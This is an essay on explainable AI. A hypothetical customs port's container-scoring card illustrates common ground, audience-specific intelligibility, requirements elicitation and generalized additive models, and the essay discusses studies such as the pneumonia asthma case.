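4. The explanation brings the parties closer together, so that S₁ ≈ S₂ and R₁ ≈ R₂, often in order to get the explainee to take some action A. The sign ≈ is a reminder that the agreement is partial and provisional, so the parties have to keep checking it.

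The reasons in step 3 can be of several kinds. The report that CREST published on the project lists clusters, beliefs and policies, and the later paper by Baber and colleagues adds single features. At the port they might look like this:

| Kind of relevance | The reason for attending | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | One or two features stand out | The declared value is under half the usual price |
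| Cluster | Several features typically occur together | Low prices, new importers and odd routes often appear on the same declarations |
| Belief | Something causes the cluster | Smugglers set up new companies and declare cheap goods to avoid attention |
| Policy | The belief justifies an action | Open such containers before they leave the port |

A trained model can usually supply the first two kinds but not the third. Baber and colleagues point out that machine models mostly contain correlations and similarities, which users can easily mistake for causes. The port's card contains nothing about smugglers' motives, so if an analyst believes the third row of the table, that belief came from a person.

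Baber and colleagues looked at several existing displays and found most of them incomplete. One, for stock-market surveillance, lists the features behind an alert but gives the trader no way to question the reasoning. Another, for loans, shows which lending rules an applicant has met or breached, but doesn't make clear what would happen if the applicant changed something. They conclude that few AI systems support even a minimal explanation. That may well have been true in 2022, but they chose a handful of examples rather than surveying the field.

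### Four moves in an explanation

In many accounts of explainable AI, the system transmits its reasons and the user accepts them. Baber and colleagues object that these accounts leave out dispute. They distinguish four moves and illustrate them with evidence from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The evidence mentions boxes that travelled by yacht and by van. Some documents describe the contents as "machine parts" or "electricals", and another mentions shoeboxes of white powder.

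- *Aligning the situation model.* The explainer draws attention to particular features, here the boxes and the places. Both analysts need to agree on some geography, such as that the sea separates Roscoff from Exmouth, that a road connects Exmouth to Leeds, and that a certain warehouse is in Leeds. Without this, the yacht and the van have no connection.
- *Challenging the situation model.* The explainee disputes the features or asks for clarification. A colleague might ask what shows that the boxes on the yacht are the ones in the van.
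- *Aligning relevance.* The explainer gives the reason for choosing these features. In this case it is a belief that all the boxes contain white powder and that the other descriptions are deliberately misleading.
- *Challenging relevance.* The explainee offers a different reason or asks a what-if question. If the van really had carried electrical goods, would anything else in the evidence look different?

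The explainer may want the colleague to act, for instance by requesting forensic reports on the recovered boxes or searching other interviews for mentions of boxes. An explanation may also never lead to agreement, since a jury could accept every fact about the journeys and still not accept that the boxes contained powder.

The port's analysts could use all four moves with one another. The tool as supplied allows at most the first, because the card draws their attention to certain features but has no place for a reply.

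### Disagreements that users overlooked

Baber and colleagues also apply the framework to an earlier experiment by Baber and Morar, in which participants tried to reduce congestion by controlling the traffic lights on highway ramps. The screen showed a map, the ramp in question and a chart of traffic density and flow rate. Participants had to act only if density was high, by reducing a high flow rate or increasing a low one. Each participant chose an action, a reason and a reading of the chart. They then compared these answers with the computer's, which were sometimes wrong, and changed their own if necessary before submitting them.

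Participants often overlooked that the computer's answer concerned a different ramp. In the framework's terms, they did not notice that their situation model differed from the computer's. They also often missed that the computer had misread the chart, especially when it also had the wrong ramp. This second disagreement was over a belief about what the traffic was doing. Participants also tended to treat the computer's answer as something to confirm, when it was supposed to support their own decision. Baber and colleagues consider this a particular problem when the computer is right more than 80% of the time but not always. Users have to check such a computer in detail, which would be unnecessary if it were always right or usually wrong.

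The result is useful to anyone designing a display because everything the participants needed was on the screen, yet placing two answers side by side did not ensure that they saw how the answers differed. A port analyst with two similar container numbers in the queue could make the same mistake as the participants who overlooked the ramp. But Baber and colleagues do not say how often the errors occurred, and they use the experiment to illustrate their framework, not to compare it with another way of explaining.

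### The guidelines

CREST derives five guidelines from the framework:

1. Include the relevant causes. They should directly affect the event or account for most of it, and they should be plausible. If a person set the cause in motion, it should be something the person did deliberately.
2. Include the relevant features, meaning the key features of the situation and the goals of both parties.
3. Suit the explanation to the audience's understanding and to what it wants from the explanation.
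4. Make the explanation interactive, so that the explainee takes part.
5. Where necessary, give the explainee information to act on.

The later paper adds that an explanation should make clear whether its relevance is based on a statistical cluster, a causal belief or a policy, and that the explainee should be able to challenge it with counter-examples.

The line "low declared value, new importer" partly follows the second guideline and barely follows the others. A better version might read: "The declared value is less than half the usual, and the importer has made fewer than three earlier shipments. Inspections of similar containers have often found undeclared goods (a statistical pattern; cause unknown). Check whether the importer has traded under another name." An analyst could act on this and would know what kind of claim it is, but still could not reply to it. The guidelines come from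 a theory and a reading of earlier research, so the customs service would have to test whether such a line improves decisions.

### Evidence from the way people explain things

Research on explanation between people supports much of the framework. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He draws four main findings from the literature:

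- People ask why one thing happened *instead of another*. An analyst may want to know why this container is in the queue when a similar one from the same factory is not.
- They expect one or two selected causes, not a complete list.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, although truth and likelihood still matter. By this finding, a confidence score of 0.7 explains very little.
- They explain socially, adjusting what they say to what they think the other person believes.

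An experiment directly supports the last finding. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a fight at school. The report covered both George's character and the circumstances. Each participant then had to explain the assault to another person, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances or about neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener did not know, so their explanations of the same assault varied with the listener.

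A second experiment shows that irrelevant details can weaken the effect of a useful one. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him predicted higher grades for 3 hours of study, and lower grades for 31, than those who knew only the hours. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that people normally assume an explainer has a reason for mentioning something. Users may make the same assumption about a screen that lists twelve features for every container.

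These studies are about people explaining things to other people. Miller expects the findings to apply to AI systems too, because people apply human expectations to machines, but he accepts that building the findings into a system will not be feasible for every application.

An explainer cannot do all of this tailoring in advance, because the question often changes during the exchange. An analyst may ask why a container has a high score and learn that the price is the reason. The analyst then remembers that the market for those goods has just collapsed, and wants to know how old the price list is. No stored profile of the analyst would have predicted this second question, which came from comparing the answer with other knowledge. Both parties therefore helped decide what needed explaining.

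### Measuring an explanation by what the listener does with it

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make the dependence on the listener exact. They treat an explanation as a message to someone who faces a decision, and measure how much better that person decides after hearing it:

G(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ π(a) R(a, w)

Here m is the message, w is the actual causal situation, and R(a, w) is the reward for taking action a in that situation. The listener chooses a with probability π(a | m) after hearing m, and with probability π(a) otherwise. The explanation helped if G is positive, but saying nothing would have been better if G is negative.

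On the port's card, a total of 5 can arise in two ways: from a new importer and an odd route (3 + 2), or from a low price, a new importer and a past fine (4 + 3 − 2). An analyst who sees only the total, and knows that this week's dock strike explains the odd routes, wants to release the container in the first case and open it in the second. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the analyst thinks the two cases equally likely, then guessing without an explanation has an expected reward of 0. In the first case, the message "the route added 2 points" leads the analyst to release the container, so G = 1 − 0 = 1. The message "the importer is new" is also true, but it fits both cases, so taken literally it leaves the analyst guessing, and G = 0.

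Harding and colleagues use this approach to reinterpret an old example about a fatal carriage accident. A doctor attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took such cases to show that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all four describe parts of the same chain of causes, and that each picks the part that matters for their listeners' decision. If the doctor had witnessed the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, talking about haemorrhage would be unhelpful.

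The theory also reproduces an experimental finding. People tend to name the unusual cause when an event needed two causes together, and the usual one when either would have been enough. Harding and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the listener wants to know what to change to get a different outcome.

Their account supports the view that an explanation must suit its audience and purpose, but it gives less support to the idea of negotiation. The speaker in their model already knows the causes and wants to help, and the listener draws conclusions without replying. An analyst with news of a dock strike would have no way to tell the speaker. Unlike Baber and colleagues' condition of alignment, the formula ties the reward to the actual situation, so an explanation that leads both parties to share a mistake can score below zero.

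### Three cases at the port

The difference between common ground and the other two ideas is easiest to see where one is present and another is missing.

| Case | Intelligibility for the analyst | Transparency | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst can work out the score but disputes the reason for it | High | Partial: the points are visible, the route index is not | Missing |
| The supplier discloses everything | Low | High | Missing |
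| Everyone accepts the same wrong reason for the −2 | High | Partial | Present, but false |

In the first case, a container from a new importer arrives by an odd route and scores 5, and the analyst can see that it would score 3 without the route. The analyst and the tool are using the same features, so their situation models agree. They differ about relevance, because the scoring system adds points for an odd route as a warning sign, while the analyst attributes this one to the strike. If the only buttons are "release", "ask for papers" and "inspect", the analyst releases the container and the disagreement is not recorded, so analysts will face it again with the next diverted ship. Making the card easier to read would not help, since the analyst already read it correctly.

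In the second case, the supplier hands over the code, the training records, the method behind the route index and a log of every score. This ends the secrecy, and an auditor may be able to make good use of the material, but an analyst with ten minutes per container cannot. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the supplier has made a very long presentation and nobody has accepted it. Even an auditor who worked out exactly how a detour affects the index would not have settled with the analysts whether detours matter during a strike.

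The third case is the most dangerous. A training officer tells new analysts that the card subtracts 2 points because importers who have paid a fine "have learnt their lesson". The analysts find this convincing, the supplier's staff repeat it, and everyone treats fined importers as reformed. The real reason is the police searches at the port of loading, and nobody who believes the officer will revisit the −2 when those searches stop. The officer described the model correctly, since it does subtract 2 points, but misidentified the real-world cause. People can also share a false belief about the model itself, if a post-hoc explanation names features that the model did not use.

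An experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, described in Miller's review, suggests how easily such an account can spread. Participants received a description of a car accident that contained false assumptions. They later recalled these assumptions as facts when the description came from a neutral bystander, even if they had seen the correct facts beforehand, but not when it came from the driver. Analysts may well regard a training officer or software as neutral, like the bystander.

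Common ground can also exist without much transparency. An analyst and a manager may agree on why a container deserves inspection even if neither has seen the tool's code. CREST treats reaching this kind of agreement as part of the problem, because people who communicate with each other using an AI system also need common ground.

### Whether a model can share common ground

Clark and Brennan define common ground partly by what each party believes about the other, and the port's card has no beliefs. In its own guide for managers, CREST similarly says that an algorithm has no belief about why its results arise, and that people may imagine a process quite unlike the real one. For example, an AI system playing the video game Pong calculates the ball's end point from the angle and force of impact and ignores its path, but someone watching might assume that the system follows the ball across the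 screen.

The simplest reply is that the beliefs belong to people. Someone at the supplier may have a reason for the −2, and the customs service can ask for that reason and the name of someone who stands by it. If nobody has a reason, the −2 reflects only a pattern in old records, and analysts should know that. On this view, the supplier, the analysts and their managers are the ones who need to agree, and the tool is a means for them to communicate.

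Spillner, Zargham and colleagues reply differently in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, by weakening the definition of common ground to any knowledge that the user and the system both have, whether or not either knows that the other has it. A system then needs only stored facts and rules to have common ground with a user. In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and the owner asks why. "It has to stay cool" is true but useless, because the owner already knows it. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold today. The robot uses a record of earlier exchanges to estimate which fact will be new to the owner, and its explanation should give that fact, which is the "uncommon ground".

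This is workable for a system whose knowledge consists of explicit facts and rules, the kind Spillner and colleagues designed it for, so it would suit the port's card better than it would suit a neural network. The drawback is that an analyst who does not know whether the score already allows for the strike has to find out every time, whereas two colleagues can stop checking once each knows that the other has heard about it.

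Language models make the objection less obvious because they can generate a reason, and a reply when that reason is challenged. The analyst still needs to know whether the reason is related to how the tool calculated the score.

Researchers have trouble isolating the effects of common ground even between people. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that in many experiments, a simpler theory could explain the effects attributed to it. People may do better because they have more information, not because they share it. To show an effect of common ground, an experimenter has to keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. The customs service could apply this to its own trials by giving two groups of analysts the same facts about the card and letting only one group confirm with the tool which facts it had used. If both groups decided equally well, the dialogue's only benefit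 would be the information it delivers, which analysts could get more easily without it.

### Agreement and truth

The third case at the port shows that people can agree on something false. CREST's *AI and System Developers* gives a reason to expect this, which is that people are very good at inventing a story to connect the few features a display picks out, particularly if they had the story in mind beforehand. An analyst who already suspects an importer will find support for that suspicion in almost any list of features.

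The framework addresses this by requiring that explainees be able to challenge an explanation. CREST recommends what-if questions, such as a loan applicant asking what would happen if monthly outgoings were lower. At the port, an analyst could ask what a container would score if the importer had never been fined. The answer, 2 points more, might prompt someone to ask why the score would rise. Such questions help only to a limited extent, because the answers describe the score, not the contents of the container. A challenge also requires someone who disagrees, and nobody disagreed with the training officer.

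It can also be difficult to decide whether the system or the user should give way. Baber, in his article for CREST, notes that when a film recommendation misses a user's taste, the system can adapt to the user or nudge the user towards its own choice. Nudging is justified only if the system has a correct model of the best outcome and the user accepts that it does. With films, the user judges the outcome, but at the port neither the analyst nor the supplier can settle by discussion whether a container holds contraband.

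The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats agreement as proof. Common ground helps an analyst use an account properly and notice when it no longer applies, but the account still needs independent evidence. For the −2, getting that evidence means opening a random sample of fined importers' containers, comparing the results with those for other importers, and repeating the comparison after any change in police practice.

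### The cost in time

An analyst with ten minutes per container cannot discuss each one. Clark and Brennan list eleven of what they call the costs of communicating. The speaker has to plan and produce a remark, the listener has to receive and understand it, and both have to do such things as start the exchange, change speakers and repair mistakes. These costs depend on the medium. Typing takes more effort than talking and makes it harder to time an "okay" so that it doesn't interrupt.

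People keep their explanations to each other short because they try to minimise the work they do together. Software weakens this restraint, because a program can produce a page of text with almost no effort while the analyst must still do all the work of reading it. A supplier therefore has little reason to keep explanations brief unless the customer insists. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment suggests that the extra text may make decisions worse as well as slower.

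The best reply to the objection is that the grounding criterion requires only enough understanding for the current purpose. For most containers, analysts may need only to glance at which conditions applied. They can save their questions for cases where the score conflicts with something they know. Some agreements also cover many cases at once. Suppose the strike diverts enough ships to put 30 extra containers in the queue, and an analyst spends four minutes on each, or two hours in total, working out that it is there only because of its route. In a fifteen-minute exchange, the analyst and whoever maintains the tool could agree to suspend the route condition until the strike ends. This would save most of the two hours, provided that someone records the agreement where the next shift can find it and restores the condition when the ships return to their usual routes.

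## Working out what each person needs to understand

An analyst and an engineer who agree to suspend the route condition during a strike need to know different things about the tool. The analyst has to see which containers are in the queue only because of their route, and the engineer has to know where to switch the condition off and whether anything else depends on it. The manager who approves the change needs neither, only how many more containers will clear without a check. A contract clause such as "the system shall be explainable" does not distinguish among these needs.

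The deployer can replace the clause with questions, each tied to a person, a moment and a standard for the answer. For example, a requirement could read, "With the container's screen open, an analyst shall be able to say within one minute whether the score already counts the route." The customs service can find the right questions by reasoning from people's goals or by asking the people themselves, but each method misses some.

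### Three goals and three kinds of intelligibility

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, start from goals. They argue that intelligibility has no value in itself and matters only as far as it helps someone achieve something. They distinguish three groups:

- *Affectees* are people whom the system affects but who neither use nor build it, such as the port's importers. They can change the inputs at most, so they need *difference-making intelligibility*: if the inputs had been different, how would the output have changed?
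- *Users* work with the finished system to achieve a goal of their own. They need *function-based intelligibility*: what the system is trying to do, what its output means, and under which conditions it does or does not work acceptably.
- *Engineers* design, build and alter the system. They need *causal-process intelligibility*, which covers the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any later adjustments.

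Someone can know which inputs make a difference without knowing anything about the method. They may know that a program returns x² − y², for example, but not whether it squares and subtracts or multiplies (x − y) by (x + y). Zhou and Danks think an importer can ignore the method, and they say the exact algorithm is "almost always irrelevant to a User" as well. Users do need more than a good track record, because they cannot tell from the record alone whether a new case falls within the range where the system works. An analyst can discount a low score on frozen fish if they know that past inspectors rarely opened refrigerated containers, but not if they know only that the tool has a recall of 75%.

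The argument is philosophical. Zhou and Danks accept one uncomfortable consequence of it, that a false but simpler account can make a system more intelligible, provided it is wrong only about conditions the user never meets. The training officer's story about importers who "have learnt their lesson" would pass that test while the police kept searching their containers, but would fail it without warning once the searches stopped.

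### An analyst who must defend a finding

The claim that users need to know what a system does rather than how it works is more plausible for an analyst working through a queue than for one who has to justify a decision later. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong asked six experienced defence intelligence analysts in the UK to describe a memorable piece of work from start to finish. Before releasing an assessment, the analysts had colleagues challenge it, and one described appointing a devil's advocate. They also recorded their caveats and sources so they could answer anyone who came back "a month later, or 3 years later" and asked why they had said it.

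Suppose an importer appeals three months after an analyst held its container. The analyst can say what the card is for and where it is weak, which is knowledge of its function. The importer's lawyer will then ask which conditions applied to this container, which is difference-making knowledge. If the lawyer suspects that the price list was out of date that day, the analyst needs a record of the run. The question of how the supplier set the points arises only if the dispute concerns the −2 or the route index, and then the analyst mainly needs the name of someone who can answer it.

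Zhou and Danks could reply that they classify people by goals, not jobs, and expect them to move quickly from one set of goals to another. On this view, the analyst at the hearing has temporarily taken on an importer's goal. Zhou and Danks also say that a description of the system's functions will usually imply which inputs make a difference. The first point defends the classification but makes it less useful to a buyer, because anything else that users turn out to need can be assigned to another group. The second point does not hold for the port's card, because nobody could infer from "ranks containers for inspection" that a past fine lowers the score. Their claim that users can ignore the algorithm mostly holds in this case, but an analyst who knew only the tool's function could not defend the decision.

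### Questions that arise when a system misbehaves

Lim and Dey ran two experiments to find out what people want to know about context-aware systems, the kind Bellotti and Edwards had written about. In the first, 250 people read scenarios in which such systems acted in everyday situations, and reported the questions that came to mind. In the second, the researchers asked people which of several types of information they would want. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists the resulting types: what the system takes in, what it can put out, how it works, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if things changed, what else it is doing, how certain it is and how to control it.

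Participants wanted more of this information when the system behaved inappropriately. At the port, that supports keeping the screen sparse for ordinary containers and offering more when a score looks odd. But people can react only to errors they notice. Nobody will question a smuggler's container that scores 2 and looks harmless, so a tool that gives explanations only on request won't help with its most serious mistakes. The participants were also imagining everyday applications, and none had to sign a decision.

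Liao and colleagues adapted this approach to machine learning. They drew up a bank of questions that existing explanation methods could answer and discussed it with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. The designers reported 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, of which the bank already covered 124. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as specific to one product and added the remaining 24 to the bank. Several designers said users want to know the reason for a prediction because it determines what they do next. One, who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, said that users can do nothing if the cause is the weather, but a smaller problem may need only a phone call.

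The bank works well as a checklist, but it is indirect evidence of what users want because designers were speaking for them. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few later papers that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically.

### What professionals ask for

For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half expressed any interest in explanations, which surprised the researchers. They asked more often about the data than about the system's inner workings, and they wanted to see edge cases, where a system reaches the limits of what it can handle. Several preferred to change inputs and watch the result. Many wanted access to a trusted engineer. One had to brief commanders and disliked having to say, in effect, "I do not really know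 how this answer came out".

Hoffman and colleagues used the interviews to compile a "playbook" that lists, for each role, what people want explained, whom they need to reach and what an explainer should beware of. Their evidence partly contradicts Zhou and Danks, since 11 of the 18 interviewees said that they or others sometimes need to get into the technical details. But only four described themselves as end users, and all four now had a different main job. The interviews are therefore little evidence of what someone with ten minutes per container needs to understand.

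Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed people closer to that position. Their 23 participants, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, were treating cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. The mathematics behind the model mattered significantly less to them.

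Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care. The staff wanted reasons connected to the patient and the task, given in the tone of a colleague's advice, and help with wording and justifying their records. They never asked how an algorithm worked. Meske and colleagues conclude that practitioners need an answer to "Why does this make sense?", whereas most explanation methods address "How did the algorithm decide?" This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers sorted the interviews under five headings already derived from theory, and many of the remarks they quote are about paperwork and training, not AI recommendations, and people seldom ask how a system works when it is not in front of them.

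The groups agree that the mathematics is not their first concern, but they differ over whether they want to understand the single case or the system in general. Wysocki and colleagues' clinicians, who had to decide about one patient at a time, wanted both. Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees referred more to understanding the system in general, probably because many of them bought, built or evaluated systems. The port's analysts decide about single containers, but would need to understand the system in general during training.

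### Why stated wants are an unreliable guide

Wysocki and colleagues also tested what their participants had asked for. Each participant decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients, with advice from a tool called CORONET. For the first five patients, the tool gave only a recommendation and a score. For the other five, it added a plot of earlier patients and a bar chart showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. Participants mostly found the charts easy to read, but their satisfaction, trust and self-rated understanding of the tool did not change significantly.

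Two of the ten patient cases tested whether participants would follow wrong advice. CORONET advised discharging both patients because it judges only how severe a case of COVID-19 is likely to be, but they needed admission because of their cancer or its treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice for one patient, when they had only the score, and 11 did so for the other, when they also had the charts. The drop may mean little, because the two patients differed and everyone saw them in the same order. The more useful finding is that nearly half followed the wrong advice even with the requested explanation on the screen. A chart of contributing features cannot show a danger that the tool never considers. A statement about the tool's function, such as "This tool ignores emergencies caused by the cancer", would have been more relevant, as Zhou and Danks would predict. Participants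 most often asked for information about uncertainty, but the study did not test this because CORONET does not report it.

The study is small, but it shows that people can want an explanation, receive it, read it easily and still decide badly. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments with real tasks. Interviews have other weaknesses too. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to any explanation on offer because refusing has no visible advantage. Users also cannot ask about weaknesses they don't suspect. For example, an analyst who assumes that the price list updates every night will not ask for its date. Zhou and Danks also point out that asking people whether they understand a system measures only whether they feel that they do.

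A deployer still has to start by asking people what they need explained, and the answers depend on the method used. Klünder compared interviews, focus groups and a survey about personnel software at a German consulting company. Nine interviewees first spoke freely and named an average of 10.7 distinct needs each, which rose to 14.8 after they saw a list of types of explanation. Nine others who had the list from the start averaged 11.7. Focus groups that spoke first and saw the list later produced 4.5 needs per person, and the survey produced 1.9. Of several hundred needs, only 25 came up in both the interviews and the survey, so either method used alone may miss some. But the groups were small, and a long list of needs may include many that do not matter.

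The interviewer can find out which do matter by asking what each answer is for. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* describes this approach in interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a tool that predicts harmful events. The interviewers asked which questions the AI had to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy, and then why each question mattered. Hepenstal and colleagues avoided hypothetical wishes by having analysts describe work they had already done, but this meant that the researchers, rather than the analysts, had to infer what an AI system should provide.

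The customs service could combine these methods by asking analysts to describe how they handled a difficult container, letting them list their own questions, showing them Liao and colleagues' question bank, and finally going through old cases in which the score was wrong. For each old case, the interviewer would ask what the analyst would have needed to know to notice the error. This last step brings out questions that nobody had thought to ask.

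### The port's requirements

The results might look like this. The answers are invented, and they assume the card of points, its threshold of 5 and the dock strike.

| Role | Question | Moment | Adequate answer | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New analyst | What is the score for, and where is it weak? | In training | "It ranks containers for inspection. Inspectors rarely opened refrigerated goods, so a low score on those means little." | Intelligibility |
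| Analyst on shift | Does this score already count the odd route? | When the score conflicts with something the analyst knows | "Yes. Without the route it would be 3, below the threshold." | Intelligibility |
| Analyst on shift | Are today's inputs sound? | When the whole queue looks strange | "Tuesday's price update failed. These scores use Monday's list." | Transparency of the current state |
| Analyst and the card's maintainer | Should an odd route count during the strike? | At the first diverted ship | A decision that both accept, with a reason, a name and an end date, where the next shift will see it | Common ground |
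| Shift supervisor | Why open this container and not the similar one beside it? | Before committing a team for half a day | The condition that separates the two, plus whatever the analyst knows from other sources | Common ground |
| Analyst at an appeal | Why did you hold this container? | Months later | The stored inputs, score and software version, with the analyst's own reasons and doubts from that day | Transparency of the run, then common ground with the appeal body |
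| Importer | Which facts about my shipment counted? | After a hold | "Our records show two earlier shipments. If that is wrong, send proof." | Intelligibility |
| Supplier's engineer | Why does a past fine lower the score? | Before each new version | The inspection records and the method that produced the −2 | Transparency of the making |

The analyst needs a one-line answer on shift but a full record at the appeal. The software has to store that record on the day of the shift because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. The importer's answer is deliberately narrow so that smugglers don't see the full card.

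Some rows need no explanation feature. During a strike, a telephone number for the card's maintainer may help the analysts more than another panel on the screen, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend that buyers require such a link to the developers. Other rows set requirements for the model itself, because a better display will not help if no one can say whether a score takes the route into account.

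### Developers' questions answered for operators

The usual mistake is to give operators the answers that developers need. Suppose the supplier satisfies the old clause by adding a chart for each container that shows, to three decimal places, how far the four conditions move its score from the average container's. An engineer can use the chart to check that the code applies the points correctly. The analyst can't learn from it that the price list is a day old or that refrigerated goods are a blind spot, and has to work out from the decimals whether the route was the deciding factor.

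This can happen without anyone being careless. Engineers build explanation methods to examine their own models, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* found that they were the main users in practice. When a contract requires explainability without specifying who needs it, the supplier reasonably delivers what it already has. Its staff try it out, find it clear and consider the requirement met. A designer in Liao and colleagues' study who worked on a tool for treatment decisions said doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". Doctors know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around the choice.

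Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, try to prevent the mismatch by assigning methods to groups. They consider scores for each feature's influence best suited to developers and auditors, and give operators *counterfactuals*, which show what change in the input would have produced a different output. Regulators, too, have begun to separate explanations for developers from explanations for operators. But Dhar and colleagues based their assignment on a reading of the literature, and it conflicts with Wysocki and colleagues' survey, in which 20 of 23 clinicians wanted the contributing features. Separating the question from the format of the answer eases the conflict. Operators ask which facts counted, but a ranked chart of numerical contributions is a developer's way of answering. A sentence such as "the route added 2 points, enough to put this container in the queue"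 may suit an analyst better.

The supplier can also make the opposite mistake. Nursing staff may want advice that makes sense in their own terms, and a language model can write this fluently for any recommendation, right or wrong. Meske and colleagues interviewed AI experts who warned of false explanations that users could not trace to a source. At the port, such a model might produce an explanation for the analyst that fined importers "tend to be more careful afterwards", repeating the training officer's error in more polished wording.

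## Choosing between an intelligible model and a black box with explanations added

Many of the answers in the port's table of requirements depend on the kind of model the customs service buys. With an additive model, an analyst can read from the model how much an odd route added to a score, but with a black box the analyst usually has to rely on an estimate from a separate method. Suppliers of black boxes say their models find more contraband. The customs service therefore needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an intelligible model, and how much being able to read the model would help the people who work with it.

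### How an additive model works

The port's card is a crude additive model, in which each condition either adds its fixed points or adds nothing. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) has curves in place of fixed points, so a feature such as price can contribute a different amount at every value:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

The outcome is y, and E[y] is its expected value, which is a probability when the outcome is yes or no. β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature xⱼ into a contribution. The *link function* g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

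Some features matter mainly in combination. A low price might mean little for scrap metal and a great deal for telephones. A version called GA²M therefore adds terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each single-feature term as a graph and each pair term as a heat map, in which colour shows the contribution.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to find the curves. One uses splines, which are smooth curves made of short joined pieces. The other, which Caruana and colleagues found more accurate, uses *boosting*, in which the program adds many small decision trees that each correct part of the remaining error. For a GA²M, the program first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all the pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error, and keeps the best few. It also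 shifts every curve so that its average contribution over the training data is zero, which lets an expert delete a term without raising or lowering the predictions on average. The best-known software of this kind is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM).

Suppose a second supplier offers the port such a model, and three terms matter for one container: the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) changed late, the container's weight does not match the declaration, and customs knows the shipper well.

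| Term | Contribution | Running total | Probability of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Late change of consignee | +1.2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Weight mismatch | +0.9 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Known shipper | −0.6 | −0.5 | 38% |

The last figure comes from p = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38. An analyst who has heard that the shipping firm changed owners last week may decide that its good record no longer counts. Without the term for that record, the total is +0.1 and the probability is about 52%. The model gives an unknown shipper the same result, although the new owners may be worse than an unknown shipper.

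The contributions can be added together, but the effect of each one on the probability depends on the others. The known-shipper term lowers this container's probability by 15 percentage points, but it would lower the probability by only 5 for a container with nothing else against it. Analysts need to know this, or they may read "−0.6" on a screen as a fixed number of percentage points.

### The pneumonia case

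Weld and Bansal's example of the asthma term comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

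The researchers decided not to try the networks on patients because a less accurate model, which produced rules, had included a rule predicting that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records only because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them.

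Caruana and colleagues are sure that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. The team could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they had no way to find similar patterns that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for instance, a network could have rated pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it also had the asthma error, the error was a single visible weight that they could change.

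Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. They compared it with other methods on 4,352 patients held out from training. They did the same for a second task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

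| Method | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Both black boxes combine many decision trees. The GA²M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and nearly matched the best on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, although neural networks were the reason for the original dilemma. In the 1990s they had beaten logistic regression on the pneumonia dataset by about 0.02. The GA²M beat it by 0.014, so it probably recovered most of the accuracy the hospitals had given up.

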